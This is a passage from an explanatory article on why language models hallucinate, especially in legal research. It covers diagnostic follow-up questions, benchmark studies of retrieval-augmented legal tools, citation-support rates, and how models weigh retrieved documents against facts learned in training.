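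For answers that a model can work out, having a quick way to check them seems to matter more, as the contrast between the new proofs and Epoch AI's test of invention suggests.

Checking a candidate list, unlike checking a proof, requires the official list. Anyone who has that list no longer needs a model to list the candidates. A program could also use the official list to train a model, but the model would learn only the candidates who had filed by then.

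In programming, a model's errors can be caught and corrected after it makes them. Suppose a software library renames a function, but nearly all the code in the corpus uses the old name. A model is likely to write the old name, much as it might cite an overturned decision in a legal brief. The program fails when someone runs it, and the error message identifies the unknown function, so the model can correct the name. A brief produces no such error message, and the mistake may survive until an opponent or a judge looks up the case. Programmers may therefore see fewer errors in finished work than lawyers do, even if the models' first drafts contain just as many.

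On this evidence, the best predictor for remembered facts is how much text states the current answer, and the best predictor for problems a model can solve by reasoning is whether someone can check the result quickly. None of these studies varied all four factors at once, so this conclusion relies on comparing fields that also differ in other ways. The conclusion fits the retrieval claim only for remembered facts, since the claim doesn't explain why models would do well on a new theorem and badly on a list of names.

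### How a practitioner can identify the cause

A user can't see inside the model but can learn a lot by asking a few more questions. Suppose a model tells a lawyer that the court in *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board* dismissed the appeal because the board owed no duty to landowners downstream.

The lawyer could first ask again in a new conversation, using different wording, which should be neutral. "Why did the court dismiss the appeal?" assumes the answer the lawyer wants to test, and the models that Dahl and colleagues studied often accepted false assumptions. If the answer changes to say that the court allowed the appeal, the model was probably guessing. If the answer stays the same, it may be right, or the model may have learned a common error.

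A lawyer who asks the model for its source can look up the cited case outside the model. The citation alone doesn't confirm the answer, because the model may have invented the case, relied on one that a later court overturned, or misapplied one that is still good law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research products that search documents, so their answers need the same check.

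The lawyer could also paste the judgment into the prompt and ask again. A correct answer would suggest that the model can interpret the judgment but hadn't learned or couldn't recall it. If the answer is still wrong, the problem is more likely to be how the model applies the judgment.

Finally, the lawyer could ask the same kind of question about a famous drainage case. If the model states that case's holding correctly, it can handle the subject, and thin coverage of *Pell* becomes the more likely explanation. If it describes the famous case in the same words it used for *Pell*, it was probably describing the famous case both times.

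These are the results one would expect for each cause:

| Cause of the error | Same question in new words | Correct, current document supplied | Better-known parallel case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact was never in the training text | Answers usually differ | Right | Right |
| A commoner fact displaced it | The same wrong answer, often | Right | Right, and suspiciously similar |
| The answer is out of date or from elsewhere | The same wrong answer, often | Right | Right, unless that law has changed too |
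| The model misapplied a correct fact | Answers may agree or differ | Often still wrong | Often wrong too |

The patterns are only a guide, because two guesses can agree by chance and a model may make errors in reading a long judgment that it would not make with a shorter version. Displaced and outdated facts also look similar in the table. To tell them apart, the lawyer can state the date and jurisdiction in the question, or check whether the model's answer matches an earlier version of the law.

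Giving the model the document is the most informative of these tests, but the lawyer has to find the 1931 volume first. The lawyer can then read the holding there and no longer depends on the model's memory.

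## What changes when a model can search documents

Many products now search a collection of documents, put the passages they find into the prompt and have the model answer from them. Researchers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. It should help a great deal, because models use text in the prompt more reliably than they recall text from training, as the reversal curse shows.

### From a question to a cited answer

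Suppose the lawyer asks such a product what the court held in *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board*. Most systems go through four steps:

1. The software turns the question into a search query. A simple system searches with the question as it stands, while in newer ones the model writes the query.
2. A search engine finds matching passages and ranks them.
3. The software copies the best passages into the prompt, next to the question.
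4. The model writes an answer one token at a time, as usual, and cites the passages.

A *research agent* repeats the first three steps. It reads the results, opens some of the pages and writes new queries until it is ready to answer.

*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes CompactDS, a document store that shows how the second step works on a large scale. The researchers chose its 380 billion words to resemble the text that models train on, cut them into 1.9 billion passages, and used a network to turn each passage into a vector pᵢ. The network also turns each query into a vector q, and the best matches are the passages with the highest q · pᵢ. Attention heads compare queries and keys in the same way. The full vectors would need more than 5 terabytes of memory, so a fast search through compressed versions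 first selects up to 1,000 candidates. A more accurate network then ranks those, and the top few go into the prompt.

Adding search gives the lawyer a source to open. It also keeps the system current, because its operator can add yesterday's judgment without retraining the model. With a suitable cut-off, the search can also find nothing. But each step can fail:

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
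|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | Its words differ from those in the document | The query mentions floods, but the judgment calls them inundations |
| Finding passages | Something similar ranks higher | A famous drainage case pushes *Pell* off the list |
| Filling the prompt | The passage lacks its context | It gives the losing side's argument but not the court's reply |
| Writing the answer | The model misreads the passage, ignores it or adds to it | The answer cites *Pell* for a rule that isn't in it |

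### Tests of legal research tools

By 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling RAG tools to lawyers, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim by putting more than 200 legal questions to three of the tools in spring 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. All three did better than GPT-4 without search.

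Some of the errors happened after the search found the right document. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment that struck it down, which explains the ban before rejecting it. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. It also said that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do.

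A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), had better results. In July 2025, it compared three legal products with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate. Lawyers working without AI averaged 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, and one company withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed, so the products in the results may be better than average.

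The products sometimes reported that they couldn't find the right documents, which a model without search can't do. ChatGPT reported this on eight questions, but still answered some of them from memory.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two largest companies' tools again, on a harder set of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from a person's benefits. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering yes to every question.

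The two products failed in different ways. Lexis+ AI mostly missed laws that existed, identifying only 29% of them. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all 50, half of its answers to a sample of 24 questions changed. Westlaw AI found most of the laws but also gave 596 false positives, often because it treated a related law as the one in question. For example, it took laws about deducting child support as permission to deduct food stamp debts. (It accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background to their questions, which may have caused some of these errors.)

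The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. When they checked its 181 apparent false positives by hand, they found that 135 were real laws that government lawyers had missed when compiling the answer key. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers didn't fully recheck the commercial products, but in a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw AI, only five were real laws.

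These results don't necessarily contradict those of Vals AI, whose test included only one question about all 50 states. Every participant struggled with it. If a search finds the right law 95% of the time in each state, and its errors in different states are independent, it will produce a complete list for all 50 only about 8% of the time.

### The same models with and without search

Comparing products can't show how much search contributes, because the products also use different models. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested two models with and without search on the same difficult questions. They told the models to cite a source for each factual claim, and a checking program looked up the sources. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed the check or, for coding, the percentage of answers that failed.

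| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

(GPT-5.2 used its reasoning mode.) These rates are higher than the share of false statements because a true claim also fails if its cited source doesn't support it.

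Search helped most with questions about research papers and medical guidelines, where the answer depends on the details of a particular document. It made little difference to GPT-5.2's answers on law, perhaps because many of those questions came from bar exams and concerned well-known rules the model had already learned.

Fan and colleagues also measured two kinds of failure on the questions about research papers. With search, the share of claims with a wrong or invented reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude did, and many of these are PDF files that the models couldn't open, so it may have been describing papers it hadn't read.

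Search also raises scores on medical exams, partly because the model sometimes finds the answers online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi research agent with and without web search. Search raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3% on MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, and from 28.5% to 40.6% on the harder MedXpertQA. But for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, the agent had found a web page containing both the question and its answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that such pages raised scores by at most four percentage points on any of the six tests they used, so most of the improvement seems genuine. Their estimate assumes that the questions with leaked answers were about as hard as the others.

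### Real sources that do not support the claim

Research agents also often cite relevant pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports that cited web pages. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of citations where the page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

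More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages remained relevant. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages.

The scoring was strict, so the true rates of support are probably higher than reported. A citation at the end of a passage counted as covering every uncited sentence before it, even if the model meant it to cover only the last one. Claims also failed if the checking program was uncertain. These rules may have penalised some models' citation styles more than others.

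A tool that only checks whether cases exist will approve citations to real cases that don't support the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI about the insanity defence in Missouri, then reading the case it cited and finding that "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says." *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether each cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date. Lawyers don't always check this themselves. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

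### When a document contradicts the weights

A search may find the current version of a rule when the model learned an old one in training. Both versions affect the next token, because some attention heads mainly carry information from the prompt and others mainly carry information stored in the weights. Switching off the second group doesn't reliably make the model use the current version because, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a head can change roles when the conflict between the prompt and the weights becomes slightly stronger or weaker.

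When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, measurements of how often the model follows the document vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several. In a 2021 experiment, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models still answered from memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment with fluently written false passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. Models therefore seem much more likely to follow a passage when it is convincing.

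Following a document makes a model less accurate when the document is wrong. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text contradicting that knowledge. A model that searches the web can therefore give a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly from memory. This may have happened when chatbots took false election information from the sites they cited.

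A model can also make the opposite error, giving an outdated or superseded answer from its training even when search has found the right document. This is most likely where search should be most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least persuaded by documents about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted a model's acceptance of a document better than the fact's popularity did. Magesh and colleagues describe a similar risk in law, where a model may have read far more about a general rule than about the exception that the search has found.

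### Documents and reasoning tests

Searching also improves scores on tests that people usually regard as measures of reasoning. With CompactDS, Lyu and colleagues report relative gains of 10% on MMLU, 33% on its harder successor MMLU Pro, 14% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 19% on MATH (competition problems). The baseline is the same model without documents, in this case Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024. A relative gain of 33% on MMLU Pro means that its score rose from 39.8% to 53.1%. The researchers also tried a larger Llama model with 70 billion weights:

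| Test | 8B alone | 8B with documents | 70B alone | 70B with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| MATH | 46.9% | 55.9% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 32.4% | 61% | 57% |

(The GPQA scores for the larger model are calculated from its results in physics, chemistry and biology. The 14% gain on GPQA uses the best settings for each subject, so it is larger than the gain in the table.)

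The idea that these tests mostly measure recall seems partly right for MMLU Pro, where documents closed about three quarters of the gap between the small model and the large one. It seems wrong for GPQA, where the large model did far better than the small one with documents, and documents lowered the large model's score. This search couldn't supply what the larger model had gained. Documents can still help a strong model, though. They raised the reasoning model QwQ-32B's score from 58.1% to 63.1% on a selection of the GPQA questions.

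The gains on MATH are harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues removed passages that closely matched the test questions, but worked solutions to similar problems could have remained. A model that does better with such solutions may be copying their pattern, as the smoothing version of the retrieval claim suggests, or it may have learned a method from them.

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, tested the retrieval claim more directly, though that wasn't their aim. They trained models of several sizes and then let each one search the collections it had been trained on. Search improved MMLU scores by as much as training with about five times more computation would have. It would have added little if the models were already good retrieval systems for their training text. Restricting the search to roughly the amount of text the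 models had trained on gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come only from text they had never seen. Removing passages that overlapped with the test questions also made little difference.

So these models were poor retrieval systems for their own training text. But documents did more than supply missing facts, because search substituted for more extra training in science and mathematics than in the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that the added text may also let a model process the question further. The advantage was smallest for the largest model, where search helped as much as 2.9 times more training computation, so larger models may make better use of their training text.
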